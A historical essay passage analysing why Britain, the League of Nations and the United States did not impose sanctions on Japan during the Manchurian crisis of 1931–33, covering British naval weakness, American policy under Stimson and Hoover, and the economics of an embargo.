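At a Chiefs of Staff meeting in February 1928, more than three years before the Manchurian crisis, the Admiralty and the War Office said that Singapore was not secure and that the government's policy had "completely outstripped strategy". They thought many of the tasks this policy gave them would be impossible for at least ten years.

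Because of the fighting at Shanghai, and on the advice of the Chiefs of Staff, the cabinet abandoned the Ten Year Rule on 23 March 1932. The Committee of Imperial Defence had concluded that "we cannot ignore the writing on the wall." The cabinet also promised to reconsider how to complete the Singapore base. In June the committee recommended immediate steps to finish the first stage of Singapore's defences. Officials later expected that stage to take until 1937. Herriman (1965) dates the decision to rearm to 1934, when Germany had also become a potential enemy.

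### The sanctions paper of 2 March 1932

The British government's most direct study of sanctions was *Economic Sanctions Against Japan*, dated 2 March 1932, which the cabinet received as paper CP 92(32). The advisory committee on wartime trade wrote it to judge whether sanctions by the whole League could work against Japan. Babij gives the fullest account of the committee's reasoning.

The committee acknowledged that Japan's dependence on imported raw materials was a point in favour of sanctions. But without American participation, it wrote, "the whole plan would be futile". Even with American participation, it expected many other countries to evade the embargo. It predicted that evasion, once started, "would grow like a snowball", because traders would not let their rivals take their business. The committee could not imagine any circumstances in which League sanctions would be effective.

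It then listed how sanctions might harm Britain. Law-abiding British firms would lose trade, and relations with India and Australia would suffer. Finally, sanctions might drive Japan to declare war on some or all of the countries that imposed them.

The committee warned of war, but its main conclusion was that sanctions would fail even if Japan did not fight. A stronger squadron at Hong Kong would not have stopped Swiss or Argentine merchants from trading with Japan, or brought the United States into an embargo. On this evidence, naval weakness was one of several objections to sanctions, and the committee gave more weight to the absence of the United States.

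The committee was also pessimistic about almost every target it considered. In 1926 it advised against blockading Canton, which was held by a Chinese regional government without a serious navy. In October 1933 it doubted that economic pressure could stop Germany from rearming, even if the United States and all of Germany's main neighbours took part. It was also cautious about Italy in September and October 1935, but the League imposed sanctions that autumn anyway. British governments could therefore overrule such advice when they had other reasons to act. According to Babij, naval officers generally had more faith in blockades and sanctions than the rest of the committee did.

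The committee's preparations assumed a formal state of war. In April 1933 the Committee of Imperial Defence noticed this gap and set up a sub-committee to study how Britain could put economic pressure on a country without declaring war. By then the Assembly had condemned Japan, and Japan had given notice of leaving the League. Throughout the dispute, Britain had no worked-out machinery for the peacetime sanctions that Article 16 envisaged.

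### What the Chiefs of Staff reported

The other paper, CP 104(32), contained the Chiefs of Staff's annual review of imperial defence, dated 23 February 1932, and a report of 3 March on the situation in the Far East. The review was not about sanctions. The report considered how British positions in the region would fare if war came.

The Chiefs of Staff wrote in the review, in a passage Thorne quotes, that "the position is about as bad as it could be". All British territory in the Far East, the Indian coast and the empire's trade and shipping lay "open to attack". The Chiefs blamed the Ten Year Rule, the decline of the British arms industry and a "spirit of complacent optimism" in the country, and said it would be "the height of folly" to leave the region defenceless.

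Hutton quotes the Far Eastern report's finding that Singapore's local naval defences were "at present non-existent" and that Hong Kong was "almost defenceless". The Chiefs of Staff expected Shanghai and the British positions in northern China to fall immediately. They had fresh evidence of what Japan could do. In mid-February a Japanese division had landed near Shanghai over several days and nights, in radio silence and under sporadic fire, with a skill that surprised British officers.

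The Chiefs of Staff wanted the Ten Year Rule abolished and more money for defence, which gave them a reason to overstate Britain's weakness, so their general language deserves some caution. Their specific findings are harder to discount, because the government could easily check whether Singapore had guns and docks. The two papers of early 1932 support the last part of Pratt's argument, that Britain could not have protected its possessions in the first weeks of a war.

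### What the cabinet had decided by November 1931

The cabinet had turned away from coercion several months before it received either paper. On 20 and 21 September 1931 it was busy taking sterling off the gold standard, and on 22 September it simply noted the Foreign Office's request that Japanese troops return to their earlier positions. It first discussed Manchuria in full on 11 November, when Simon, foreign secretary for less than a week, told his colleagues that Japan would not obey the October resolution. According to Hutton, Simon and the cabinet understood that the League had no means of making Japan comply and no political will for sanctions. They worried that China might appeal under Article 16, because they expected most members to refuse to carry it out.

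Cecil, who was representing Britain at the Council in Paris, wrote in a memorandum for Simon on 16 November that he gathered "anything in the nature of coercion" had been ruled out.

There is no sign that ministers had asked for military advice by then. The Committee of Imperial Defence met a few times that autumn and winter, but it discussed Spanish Morocco, the government of Syria and the annual report of the Oil Board. The Chiefs of Staff held no formal meeting between the spring of 1931 and the winter of 1932. When the cabinet's Far East committee met on 15 February 1932, Simon repeated that he opposed coercion by the League. The committee asked for military advice from Sir Maurice Hankey, secretary to both the cabinet and the Committee of Imperial Defence, who replied that he had "no concrete proposals". Ramsay MacDonald, the prime minister, closed the meeting by deciding to do nothing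 and wait for the League. The sanctions paper followed sixteen days later.

Simon's case to the cabinet on 11 November was mainly about the League and Japan's grievances against China, but naval weakness may have been a background assumption. Ministers could have known without a new paper that the Singapore base was unfinished, and the advisory committee had reported in 1926 that the navy could not blockade Japan at the outset of a war. It is plausible, as Hutton thinks, that the cabinet understood in late 1931 that it could neither stop Japan nor safely provoke it.

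Expert advice could stop a policy that a minister wanted. Babij writes that the committee's reports of 1933 and 1934 effectively ended Simon's hopes of using the League to prevent German rearmament. But Simon had never wanted sanctions against Japan, and the March 1932 paper gave him further reasons for a decision he had already made.

### Weakness and spending

British weakness in East Asia also resulted partly from earlier British choices. Successive cabinets had adopted the Ten Year Rule, renewed it and postponed the work at Singapore. *The making of imperial defence policy in Britain, 1926-1934* says that the Treasury consistently opposed reorganising imperial defence against Japan throughout those years. MacDonald's Labour government cut defence spending after taking office in 1929. He was still prime minister, now of a coalition, when the service ministers told him in February 1932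 that Britain could not oppose Japan.

Stanley Baldwin, the Conservative leader and a senior member of the coalition cabinet, complained, in Hutton's paraphrase, that Cecil and other League supporters had long campaigned for disarmament and lower naval spending, and now wanted Britain to lead the League in standing firm whatever the consequences. The complaint was fair about Cecil, but Baldwin's own government of 1924–1929 had extended the Ten Year Rule so that its assumption of no major war for ten years was renewed each day.

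Britain could still send forces to China when ministers thought enough was at stake. In January 1927, when Chinese nationalist armies were advancing on Shanghai, the cabinet sent a full infantry division, two cruiser squadrons and a small air force before it had secured the help of any other power. But that operation was much easier than a confrontation with Japan would have been. The Chinese armies had no fleet that could threaten Hong Kong or Singapore, and the British hoped for Japanese help. Farrell notes that the Chiefs of Staff were willing to place a British brigade in Shanghai under Japanese command.

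The weakness was real, even though it resulted from spending decisions. No cabinet could have built a naval base between September 1931 and February 1932. But Britain had left the base unfinished because its governments thought a war with Japan unlikely and had other uses for the money. They could have reached the same decision about Manchuria, which mattered far less to Britain than Shanghai did, even with a finished base. Hutton argues that British uncertainty about whether Japan was a threat did as much to prevent a response as material weakness.

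### The British, American and French fleets together

Britain would have been in a much stronger position against Japan if it had acted with other naval powers. The Washington treaty allowed Britain and the United States 525,000 tons of capital ships each, France 175,000 and Japan 315,000. Under these limits, the three Western fleets together could have had almost four times Japan's tonnage, and the British and American fleets alone would have had more than three times as much.

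These numbers would have improved the chances of winning a long war more than the chances of holding Hong Kong in the first month. The agreement not to strengthen Pacific bases also covered the American bases in the Philippines and Guam, so the US Navy had no fully developed base west of Hawaii. In a 1937 report for the Committee of Imperial Defence, the Chiefs of Staff judged that a British fleet at Singapore had good prospects of breaking Japan's resistance in about two years by cutting its trade. This would require cutting Japan's trade across the Pacific too, for which they wanted American help. The plan was for a major war and assumed a usable base at Singapore.

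France would have helped less than the size of its navy suggests, because its own colony in Indochina was exposed. After Japan attacked Shanghai, France advised caution, as did the Netherlands, which held the East Indies. The United States could have contributed far more. An American embargo would have closed the largest gap in any League sanctions, and American warships would have made retaliation much more dangerous for Japan. But President Hoover ruled out joining any sanctions, and senior British officials distrusted the Americans too much to want a joint policy.

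Sir Arthur Salter, a former head of the League's economic section, was one of the few prominent people in Britain who wanted to risk putting economic pressure on Japan. On 2 February 1932 he wrote to Simon that Japan was "happily more susceptible than almost any other" country to the threat of economic isolation. Later that month he said publicly that he would accept the dangers of economic pressure only if the United States took part and every country committed to sharing the consequences. By 1936 he thought governments should not consider sanctions unless they were prepared to back them with armed force.

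### The case for firmness

Cecil and Noel-Baker thought the government exaggerated the danger. Writing from Geneva at the end of January 1932, Cecil told Simon that Japanese militarism threatened both British interests and the survival of the League. Hutton reads this as a warning that if Britain held back, it would still lose Japan's goodwill, and the League would lose its credibility. In his memoirs Cecil complained that at the Paris meetings of late 1931 Simon had been unwilling even to propose that League members withdraw their envoys from Tokyo. Noel-Baker went further in 1968, writing that the League "could stop the Japanese in Manchuria" with leadership from Simon and help from Henry Stimson, the American secretary of state.

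Thorne objects that Noel-Baker argued by implication. If Japan had ignored a firm League, the members would have had to back down or fight, and Noel-Baker did not explain who would have fought or with what forces. Thorne thinks the cabinet's own papers fully document Britain's inability to fight over Shanghai. He also uses Cecil's private letters to show that Cecil himself had doubts about coercion during the crisis. By 1941 Cecil wanted to rewrite Article 16 so that members would have to act only if their action was "reasonably likely to be successful".

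Britain was not trying to coerce Japan at Shanghai, although some critics of the government cited the episode as proof that firmness worked. Britain sent warships and reinforcements and took a leading part in the negotiations, and the Japanese divisions left without attacking Hong Kong. But British gunboats also evacuated Japanese civilians from towns up the Yangtze, and Japanese warships continued to call at Hong Kong and Singapore. The British, French and American naval commanders in the city agreed that a substantial Japanese victory was the best way to restore order. The episode shows that Japan would accept mediation at Shanghai, where it was prepared to leave, but it is weak evidence of how Japan would have responded to an embargo over Manchuria.

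Thorne's argument is strong against a full embargo but weaker against smaller measures. ChinaFile criticises him for accepting the diplomats' "alibi for inaction". Officials said that even a joint withdrawal of ambassadors would have uncertain results, but they could have said this about any action. A withdrawal would have required no ships and would have provoked Japan much less than cutting off its trade.

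Britain could also have stopped selling arms to Japan without sending any ships. The cabinet finally imposed a temporary arms embargo in February 1933, but applied it to China as well as Japan. The embargo exempted existing contracts, so British firms continued to deliver arms, mostly to Japan.

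## The absence of the United States

The British committee that studied sanctions in March 1932 thought they would be futile without the United States, Japan's largest customer. If the League's members alone had stopped trading with Japan, it could have gone on selling silk to the Americans and buying their cotton and oil. American firms could also have taken over much of the business that European firms gave up, so the members would have lost business without hurting Japan much.

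A full embargo under Article 16 would also have meant turning back American ships. Britain's blockade of Germany had caused a quarrel with Washington before the United States entered the First World War, and a blockade of Japan could have caused another.

On this view, even governments that wanted to punish Japan could not have done so effectively, because they needed help from the United States, which had no duty to give it. The argument depends on how the United States would have responded to an embargo and how much the League's members knew about that.

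### A silent seat at the Council table

The League's leading governments wanted American help from the start. On 23 September 1931 Gilbert, the American consul at Geneva, reported that the powers' representatives there saw the United States as their chief hope, according to the US State Department's summary of his telegram. The same day, Drummond suggested that an American sit with the Council. Stimson replied that the United States could not take part in League action but could promise moral support. He also opposed sending a commission of enquiry to Manchuria, because he feared it would inflame Japanese nationalism and strengthen the army.

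On 5 October, in *The Secretary of State to the Consul at Geneva*, Stimson promised that the American government, "acting independently through its diplomatic representatives", would "endeavor to reinforce what the League does". The fuller text in ibiblio's *The Secretary of State to the Consul at Geneva (Gilbert)* (1931) shows that he let Drummond tell the Council's members this in confidence. Stimson was still referring League officials to the promise in January 1933.

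In mid-October Stimson went further and let Gilbert sit at the Council table. Only Japan objected, calling the arrangement illegal in principle, although its ambassador in Washington told Stimson that it had waived any objection to Gilbert's presence. TIME's *international world waltz* reported a rumour that Gilbert had sat there for a week without speaking. When the Council moved to Paris in November, Stimson sent Charles Dawes, the American ambassador in London, who stayed away from the table and dealt with the delegates privately.

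American influence sometimes slowed the League. Stimson told Dawes to keep a hand on Briand's "shoulder or coat collar" so that the Council would not move too fast against Japan, according to *Stimson in 1931 opposed war with Japanese (6-22-46)* (1946), a press report on newly released American files. Stimson claimed credit for stopping the League from sending a military commission to Manchuria, and he opposed economic sanctions as a "step to war". By the end of 1931, Chinese officials were complaining that the Americans had held the League back.

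### "Absolutely no obstacles"

In mid-November 1931 American newspapers reported that the United States had assured Japan it would take no part in League sanctions. The British ambassador asked whether this was true. On 18 November the under secretary of state, William Castle, denied it, and the State Department issued a denial to the press, saying that its position had not changed. The British still did not know whether the United States would join in sanctions.

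Stimson was more forthcoming the next day, in a telephone call to Dawes. He did not want Dawes in the room if the Council discussed sanctions, but he thought the United States would probably not interfere with an embargo. He said the most it could do itself was to denounce Japan's conduct and refuse to recognise treaties made under military pressure. He announced almost exactly this policy seven weeks later.

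Stimson telephoned again on 20 November to make sure that Dawes had understood. If the League went on to the articles on sanctions, he said, "We will offer absolutely no obstacles to that at all" (State Department, *Memorandum of Trans-Atlantic Telephone Conversation*). He hoped for a settlement but did not expect one, and without one he saw no course for the League except to go ahead. He told Dawes not to discourage Sze, the Chinese delegate, from appealing under Article 15. He also said that if the League broke down over sanctions, he would seriously consider calling a conference in Washington of the signatories of the Nine-Power Treaty, and he told Dawes to keep this idea secret. In that treaty of 1922, Japan and seven other powers had promised to respect China's independence and territory and to keep its trade open to all on equal terms.

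Stimson's assurance meant that League members could expect no American protest if they stopped their own trade with Japan. But he did not offer to stop American trade, so an embargo would still have left much of Japan's trade untouched. He also did not discuss what would happen if a British cruiser stopped an American freighter.

Even so, the assurance counts against the idea that fear of Washington held the League back that autumn. Dawes had already told Briand, the Council's president, that the Americans would not obstruct the Council, and he reported that Briand was "entirely satisfied". Yet Briand was also "very anxious" that China should not invoke Article 15 yet, because Japan had just agreed to a commission of enquiry and he still hoped for a ceasefire. He thus preferred to continue with conciliation even when American objections to sanctions looked weakest.

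In the negotiations over that commission, the League and the United States also each wanted the other to speak first. On 22 November Simon and Drummond, who thought American opinion carried the most weight with both China and Japan, asked whether Stimson would put their draft resolution to the two governments himself. Stimson approved of the draft but wanted the Council to publish it before he said so. Two days later Briand suggested that it would help if the United States expressed its views. On 25 November Dawes gave him a statement of support, on condition that nobody published it until the other Council members had agreed on the resolution and made it public.

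### Non-recognition

After the Japanese army took Chinchow, Stimson sent identical notes to Japan and China on 7 January 1932, without waiting for the League. In ibiblio's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Forbes)* (1932), he wrote that the fighting around the city had destroyed the last Chinese administration in South Manchuria. The United States would therefore not recognise any situation, treaty or agreement that violated the Nine-Power Treaty or the Pact of Paris and affected American rights in China. This refusal to treat gains made by force as lawful became known as non-recognition.

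Stimson had told the other main signatories of the Nine-Power Treaty about the note and hoped they would send similar ones, but most did not. Britain announced on 9 January that it would send no such note and had instead asked Japan to confirm that trade in Manchuria would stay open to everyone. The Dutch government thought a note inadvisable, and Belgium preferred to work through the League. France agreed with the American principles but sent no note of its own. The US State Department summarised these replies in its list of papers for 1932. They show that the other powers were slow to follow Washington even when doing so would not have reduced their trade.

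The note also led the Chinese government in Nanking to put aside its plan to ask the League for sanctions and to ask instead whether the United States would call a conference under the Nine-Power Treaty. Stimson saw no immediate need for one. For a few weeks, American policy therefore gave China a reason to delay the one request that would have forced the League to discuss Article 16.

Non-recognition was a legal position and did not restrict trade. Its supporters hoped it would matter in the long run. Stimson wrote in February that if other governments also withheld recognition, Japan would never gain valid title to what it had taken, and China would eventually recover its rights.

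### The letter to Senator Borah

After the fighting began at Shanghai, Hoover proposed that he and MacDonald appeal directly to the heads of the Japanese and Chinese governments to stop it. Stimson put the idea to MacDonald by telephone and, according to the State Department's record of the call, described it as "sensational" and "very unconventional." Hoover was evidently willing to take diplomatic risks over Shanghai, but not to use economic pressure.

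On 11 February Stimson instead suggested to Simon that Britain, the United States and any other willing countries issue a declaration upholding the Nine-Power Treaty and refusing to recognise anything done in breach of it. When he could not get British agreement quickly, he published much of the same argument under his own name, in a letter of 23 February to William Borah, chairman of the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations. The State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Consul General at Shanghai (Cunningham)* contains the letter's full text.

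Stimson used most of the letter to defend the Nine-Power Treaty and invite other governments to adopt non-recognition. In the passage most likely to worry Japan, he recalled that in 1922 the United States had given up its lead in battleship construction and agreed not to fortify Guam and the Philippines further, partly because of the promises in the treaty. He argued that nobody could discard those promises without also reopening the commitments on battleships and fortifications. A Japanese reader could take this as a hint that the Americans might start building again. But Stimson did not threaten to restrict trade, and he declined to apportion blame between Japan and China.

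The American ambassador in Tokyo reported that the letter had turned Japanese opinion further against the United States, and he again advised patience. The Spectator's *News of the Week* (1932), however, listed the letter among the influences that had brought about peace talks at Shanghai, along with the coming meeting of the Assembly and the Chinese army's resistance.

Officials in Geneva wanted to know whether anything stronger would follow. Hugh Wilson, the American minister in Switzerland, asked on 24 February whether an arms embargo against Japan would need the approval of Congress. Stimson confirmed two days later that no law provided for an embargo. A few days before the Assembly met, Wilson then reported that Drummond, the League's most senior official, opposed both American participation in the Assembly and economic sanctions against Japan.

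### Hoover, Stimson and the boycott petition

Hoover told his cabinet in the autumn of 1931 that economic sanctions were a road to war, and he did not change his mind. In May 1932, while Stimson was in Europe, Castle announced publicly that the president opposed a boycott of Japan.

Stimson was readier to put pressure on Japan, but the difference is easy to exaggerate. In 1931 he had himself called sanctions a step towards war, though by 20 November he thought the League had little choice but to try them. In early 1932 he wanted Japan to worry about what the Americans might do next, but the measures he proposed to other governments were protests, declarations and non-recognition. In January 1933, with nearly two months left in office, he told Wilson in a State Department telegram, *The Secretary of State to the Minister in Switzerland (Wilson)*, that the administration thought the use of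 sanctions "would be unwise in principle and would not have our support". Other governments received this answer, whatever Stimson privately preferred.

In February 1932 Newton Baker, a former secretary of war, and a group of university presidents petitioned Hoover and Congress to tell the League that the United States would support economic measures against Japan. *Back Door to War* (2020), an online repost of Charles Tansill's hostile history of American policy, mentions a second petition with about ten thousand signatures. It also quotes newspaper attacks on the campaign. The *New York Daily News* called the petition "foolish and provocative", and the *New York Evening Post* objected that "a handful of doctrinaire citizens" might get the whole country into war.

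There was public anger at Japan. A press report of 26 February on Papers Past describes chain letters against buying Japanese goods and college women's societies telling their members to give up Japanese silk. But a boycott by private shoppers required much less of the government than an embargo would have. The previous day's report, also on Papers Past, quotes a friend of Hoover who thought an official boycott would have no support in the cabinet and little in the Senate. It also casts doubt on an arms embargo against both Japan and China, because Americans sympathised with China and would dislike seeing it cut off too.

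A minor dispute at Shanghai suggests how an embargo might have fared. In mid-February British officials decided that British suppliers should not provide gasoline to either army. The American consul general decided not to ask American companies to do the same. Washington approved his position on aviation gasoline but also told him to seek a common policy with the British. Japanese aircraft were then bombing a city where Britain and the United States both had troops. If the two governments could not agree on fuel for those aircraft, they were unlikely to agree on stopping the silk trade.

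### How each side waited for the other

In London, even advocates of pressure such as Salter would support it only if the United States took part, while Washington would not commit itself before the League had acted. According to the press report of 25 February, American officials had made no effort to tell Britain in advance how they would respond to a request from Geneva. Later in 1932, when newspapers wrote that the League was looking to the United States for leadership, Stimson told Wilson to discourage the idea, writing that the "initiative belongs with the League" (State Department, *The Secretary of State to the Acting Chairman of the American Delegation*).

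League members did not want to start an embargo and lose their customers to American firms. Stimson feared that appearing to direct the League would annoy Japan, help its military party and provoke critics at home. He said so in January 1933, when Paul Hymans, the Belgian president of the Assembly, asked for some indication of the American attitude. He added, with some irritation, that the United States had on the whole been willing to go further than the League, and that he could not understand how anyone in Geneva still doubted the American position.

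Stimson was right about non-recognition. He had announced it two months before the Assembly adopted it, and he had worked hard to persuade the Assembly. In a call with Wilson on 3 March 1932, he complained that the Council's language had been "extremely wishy-washy" and said that he would not take part in a conference on Shanghai until he knew what he would "get in return". The State Department's record of the call also shows that he and Wilson distrusted Simon, whose junior minister had just told the Commons that Britain did not intend to follow the American policy. The next day Simon assured Wilson of his support, and on 7 March he defended non-recognition before the Assembly.

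Waiting for the United States before imposing sanctions made some sense in late 1931 and early 1932, when a League government could still hope that the Americans would follow if it moved first. After Castle's announcement in May 1932, there was much less reason to wait. But in February 1933 Eden was still telling Wilson that any positive steps against Japan should come only after the most careful discussion with the United States, as Wilson reported in *The Minister in Switzerland (Wilson) to the Secretary of State*. Franklin Roosevelt was to replace Hoover a month later, so Eden may have thought that the American position could change. Stimson had told Wilson to expect no change. If Eden took that seriously, his condition was close to a decision against sanctions.

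Stimson sent Drummond the American reply to the Assembly's report on 25 February 1933, the day after the vote. He wrote that American findings were in "substantial accord" with the League's and that the two agreed on non-recognition, and he endorsed in general terms the principles of settlement the report recommended. ibiblio's *The Secretary of State to the Minister in Switzerland, (Wilson)* (1933) reproduces the letter, which ends with the hope that Japan and China would settle their disputes peacefully. The Assembly had proposed no penalties, and Stimson did not mention any.

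### Did Simon turn down an American offer?

Many people in Britain later believed that Stimson had offered joint action against Japan in February 1932 and that Simon had refused it. If so, the American absence would be a poor excuse for the League's inaction, because Britain would have refused the help it needed. Stimson's 1936 memoir, *The Far Eastern Crisis*, encouraged the story by describing his disappointment with the British. In *Democracy and Foreign Policy* (1952), the political scientist Reginald Bassett called the story a legend that had grown up after the event. He argued that Stimson had made no such offer.

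The telephone records support Bassett on the main point. On 12 February, Stimson sent Simon a draft statement to the signatories of the Nine-Power Treaty and described it as rough and open to suggestions. The draft appears in the State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Minister in Switzerland (Wilson)*. In these exchanges, the two men discussed the wording of a declaration and a protest about the International Settlement, and neither offered an embargo.

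But Simon did cool towards the declaration. On 16 February Ray Atherton, the American chargé in London, telephoned Stimson to say that the tenor had "considerably changed". Britain would no longer present a protest over Japan's use of the International Settlement as a base, although Stimson had already discussed it with the French and Italians. Atherton personally thought Britain would sign the Nine-Power declaration only if all the other signatories, or at least certain ones, agreed to it. Otherwise, he thought, it would be content with the Council's appeal to Japan, which was due that night. Simon also wanted to concentrate on Shanghai and leave out the specific reference to Manchuria.

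According to the State Department's transcript, Stimson said of Britain, "I think she has let us down." He objected that requiring every signatory to agree would give each of them a veto, and that dropping Manchuria would look like surrender. But he did not treat the conversation as a refusal. Two days later he told Atherton that he had revised the draft to meet all of Simon's suggestions, and to hold it until the time seemed right. He also recorded his view in the State Department's *Memorandum by the Secretary of State of a Trans-Atlantic Telephone Conversation* (1932) that the United States "ought not to act alone". Within a week he had sent the letter to Borah instead.

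Simon can fairly be criticised for delaying and diluting a joint statement that would have done Britain little harm. He preferred to act through the League, where the Council's appeal of 16 February already included a version of non-recognition, and less than a month later he voted for a stronger one in the Assembly. His hesitation made the British and American governments look divided, but it did not prevent an embargo, because Stimson had none to offer and Hoover would not have allowed one.

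### Non-membership and unwillingness

American power was unavailable for a League embargo because the United States did not belong to the League and its president opposed sanctions. The president's opposition limited what was possible more than non-membership did, though people who blame the American absence often mean non-membership.

If the United States had joined the League in 1920 and Hoover had still been president in 1931, it would have held a permanent seat on the Council and could have blocked any resolution under Article 11, as Japan did. Its vote would also have counted under Article 15, so it could have stopped even the report of February 1933, although Stimson's support for the report's conclusions makes that unlikely. Since each member judged breaches of the Covenant for itself, Hoover could have decided that Article 16 did not apply, as the British and French governments did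 in practice. The United States might have been one more great power on the Council arguing against sanctions.

Membership would still have changed a few things. The United States would have had the same legal duty as other members to join an embargo once it accepted that there was a breach, and the same claim to help with its losses. League navies would have had less reason to fear a clash with American shipping. An American delegate at the meetings would also have found it harder to avoid discussing an embargo than Dawes did in his hotel. Other governments might then have learned for certain in November 1931, rather than in 1932, that the United States would not join one. Knowing this earlier would probably have made them more cautious.

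American absence also cannot explain why the League held back from measures that did not depend on trade, such as recalling ambassadors or expelling Japan. In 1935 the League imposed sanctions on Italy although the United States was still not a member. Italy relied less on American customers than Japan did, so the risk of failure was smaller, but the members evidently did not think they needed American membership to act at all.

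The Soviet Union, the other great power outside the League, could have threatened Japan more directly than any League member, because it had a long frontier with Manchuria and part-owned the Chinese Eastern Railway in the north of the region. In September 1931, Soviet officials indicated that they cared only about the railway and would not use force to protect their interests in Manchuria. In late February 1932 the railway refused to carry Japanese troops along its eastern line, but Moscow gave permission within days, according to telegrams from Harbin in the US State Department's list. A year later the Soviet government declined the Assembly's invitation to join its advisory committee. The United States did not recognise the Soviet government until November 1933, which made an agreement between the two absent powers harder still.

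## The Great Depression and the cost of cutting off trade

Countries that imposed an embargo on Japan would have lost customers and suppliers when world trade was already collapsing. People who blame the Great Depression for the League's inaction can mean that governments refused to lose more trade, that the economic crisis left ministers no time for Manchuria, or that the slump cut the defence budgets needed for coercion. These claims need different evidence and apply to different months.

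### The crisis of September 1931

Bank failures in Austria and Germany in the spring and summer of 1931 set off a run on the pound. The Labour government split over cuts to unemployment benefit and resigned on 24 August. MacDonald stayed on as prime minister of a coalition that hoped to save the gold standard, under which the Bank of England exchanged pounds for gold at a fixed rate. The coalition's emergency budget of 10 September cut public pay. On 15 September sailors of the Atlantic Fleet at Invergordon, in Scotland, refused to take their ships to sea because some of the lowest-paid men faced a 25 percent pay cut. The mutiny lasted two days, and news of it sent more money out of London. The charge at Mukden went off on 18 September. On 21 September, the day China appealed to the League, Britain left the gold standard.

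Between August and November, when the cabinet held its first full discussion of Manchuria, the coalition won a general election and Britain had three foreign secretaries. One of them, Lord Reading, was still worried about the markets on 19 October, when he heard that Stimson meant to withdraw Gilbert from the Council table. According to the US State Department's summary of their telephone call, Reading feared that people would take this as American disapproval of the League, with "disastrous political and financial results". In this case, financial anxiety made him want more visible cooperation at Geneva.

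Chiang Kai-shek, the head of the Chinese government, complained to the British, French and American ministers in mid-October that Japan's general staff was exploiting the world's preoccupation with the economic crisis. He was probably right that the crisis helped the army once it had moved. The crisis is less likely to have determined when the army moved, since the officers in Manchuria had been preparing for months and could not have known when Britain would leave the gold standard.

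Distraction is a good explanation for the slow British response in September and October 1931, when Japanese troops were taking the main cities of southern Manchuria. But it does not explain well why ministers still proposed no sanctions in 1932 and 1933, when they had time to consider them. By February 1932 the cabinet had a committee on the Far East, and a year later ministers knew weeks in advance that the Assembly was going to condemn Japan.

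### Defence budgets

The slump held back British defence spending, which fell to about £103 million in 1932–33, its lowest level between the wars. When the cabinet dropped the Ten Year Rule in March 1932, it added that this did not entitle the armed forces to spend more without regard to the country's finances. The Treasury had argued that Britain could neither fight nor pay for a major war in the Far East, and that the financial risks were for the moment more serious than the military ones.

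But the Ten Year Rule and the delays at Singapore went back to the 1920s. The cuts of 1931 and 1932 therefore explain little of Britain's weakness during the dispute, though they explain more of its slow recovery afterwards. The mutiny had almost no effect on the balance of forces in East Asia, because the Atlantic Fleet served in home waters and the trouble ended soon after the government promised to review the worst of the pay cuts.

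### What Japan bought and sold

Japan's exports in 1930 were worth 1,470 million yen and its imports 1,546 million, according to the Lytton report's chapter on Japan's economic interests (reprinted in *李顿调查团档案文献集*, a Chinese collection of the commission's documents). A yen was then worth about half a US dollar.

Raw silk was Japan's largest export. Almost four-fifths of it went to the United States in these years, according to *Manchuria* (Lynskey, 1934), a pamphlet for an American Catholic peace association. Japan's cotton cloth and other manufactures went mainly to Asia. Japan had to import the raw cotton for this cloth. Raw cotton was its largest import, and nearly all of it came from the United States and India. Japan also bought most of its oil abroad, chiefly from the United States and the Dutch East Indies, and most of its wool from Australia.

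Food was a smaller weakness. The Lytton report found that foodstuffs had made up 8 to 15 per cent of Japan's imports in recent years, depending on the rice harvest. Japan also got rice from its colonies in Korea and Taiwan, and an embargo could not stop those shipments.

China took 17.7 per cent of Japan's exports in 1930 and supplied 10.4 per cent of its imports. These figures exclude Hong Kong and the leased territory around Dairen, the port through which most of Manchuria's trade passed. The parts of the British Empire, which Japan's trade returns listed separately, together took roughly a fifth of Japan's exports and supplied a quarter or more of its imports. India was by far the largest partner among them.

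The slump had already damaged Japan's trade with the United States. By Lynskey's figures, two-way trade came to just over $360 million in 1931, $82 million less than the year before. She attributed the drop to falling demand for silk.

### An embargo with and without the United States

The Lytton report's figures for Japan's markets allow a rough estimate of the share an embargo could have closed. They seem to be for 1929, since they nearly match the shares Lynskey gives for that year.

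| Market | Share of Japan's exports | Embargo by League members only | Embargo with the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 42.5% | Open | Closed |
| China, Hong Kong and the leased territory | 24.7% | Closed, except ports under Japanese control | Closed, except ports under Japanese control |
| Rest of Asia | 17.9% | Mostly closed | Mostly closed |
| Rest of the world | 14.9% | Mostly closed | Mostly closed |

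Even if every League member had obeyed, an embargo without the United States could have closed at most 57.5 per cent of Japan's export market. The other 42.5 per cent, Japan's sales to the United States, would have been worth about 625 million yen on 1930 export totals, enough to pay for two-fifths of that year's imports. The actual American share in 1930 was nearer a third because the price of silk had fallen so far, and sales at that level would have paid for about a third of imports. Either way, Japan could have kept buying American cotton and oil without touching its gold reserves.

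If the United States had joined in sanctions, Japan would have kept only its trade with the Soviet Union and a few smaller states outside the League, trade through ports its own army held, and smuggled goods. It would have lost almost all its silk sales at once, and it could not have redirected them because no other country bought nearly as much silk as the United States.

The calculation covers only the first weeks, before traders adjusted. Over several months, an embargo by League members alone would have weakened. Japan would have lost Indian cotton, Australian wool and oil from the Dutch East Indies. But in 1931 prices were very low and American growers and oil companies had more cotton and oil than they could sell, so they would have welcomed Japan's orders. The wool would have been harder to replace.

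### What contemporaries expected

The best-known study of whether economic sanctions could keep the peace began in August 1931, a month before the explosion at Mukden. The Twentieth Century Fund, an American research foundation, asked Nicholas Murray Butler, the president of Columbia University, to organise a committee on the question. The committee published a short report in March 1932 and a longer book, *Boycotts and Peace*, later. According to the economist J. E. Meade's review in The Spectator in March 1933, the book proposed that the signatories of the Pact of Paris agree to consult if fighting broke out. They would stop arms shipments to the aggressor, then add whatever other economic measures seemed practical in the case.

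The book's research compared how well different kinds of country could withstand a boycott. Countries that could not make their own munitions were extremely vulnerable. Among those that could, some would give in when they ran out of raw materials, and others only when they ran short of food. Japan made most of its own weapons and imported fairly little food, so by this reasoning a boycott would have had to work by cutting off raw materials, and the pressure would have grown as stocks of cotton and oil ran down.

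Meade thought that sanctions might work in most cases, but that the committee had underestimated how hard they would be to organise. Each government would still decide for itself who the aggressor was and what to do about it. Some countries would lose their main market while others moved into the markets the offender had left, and he thought the gainers might have to compensate the losers. Under Article 16, League members had already promised to help one another bear such losses. But the League had no working compensation scheme, and in 1932 few finance ministers would have been willing to fund one.

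British officials were more concerned that Japan could switch suppliers. In its 1920s studies, the advisory committee on wartime trade assumed that Japan could get everything it needed for a war from the United States. According to Babij, the committee also found that Japan financed most of its exports in the United States, so London banks could not have cut off Japan's trade credit by themselves.

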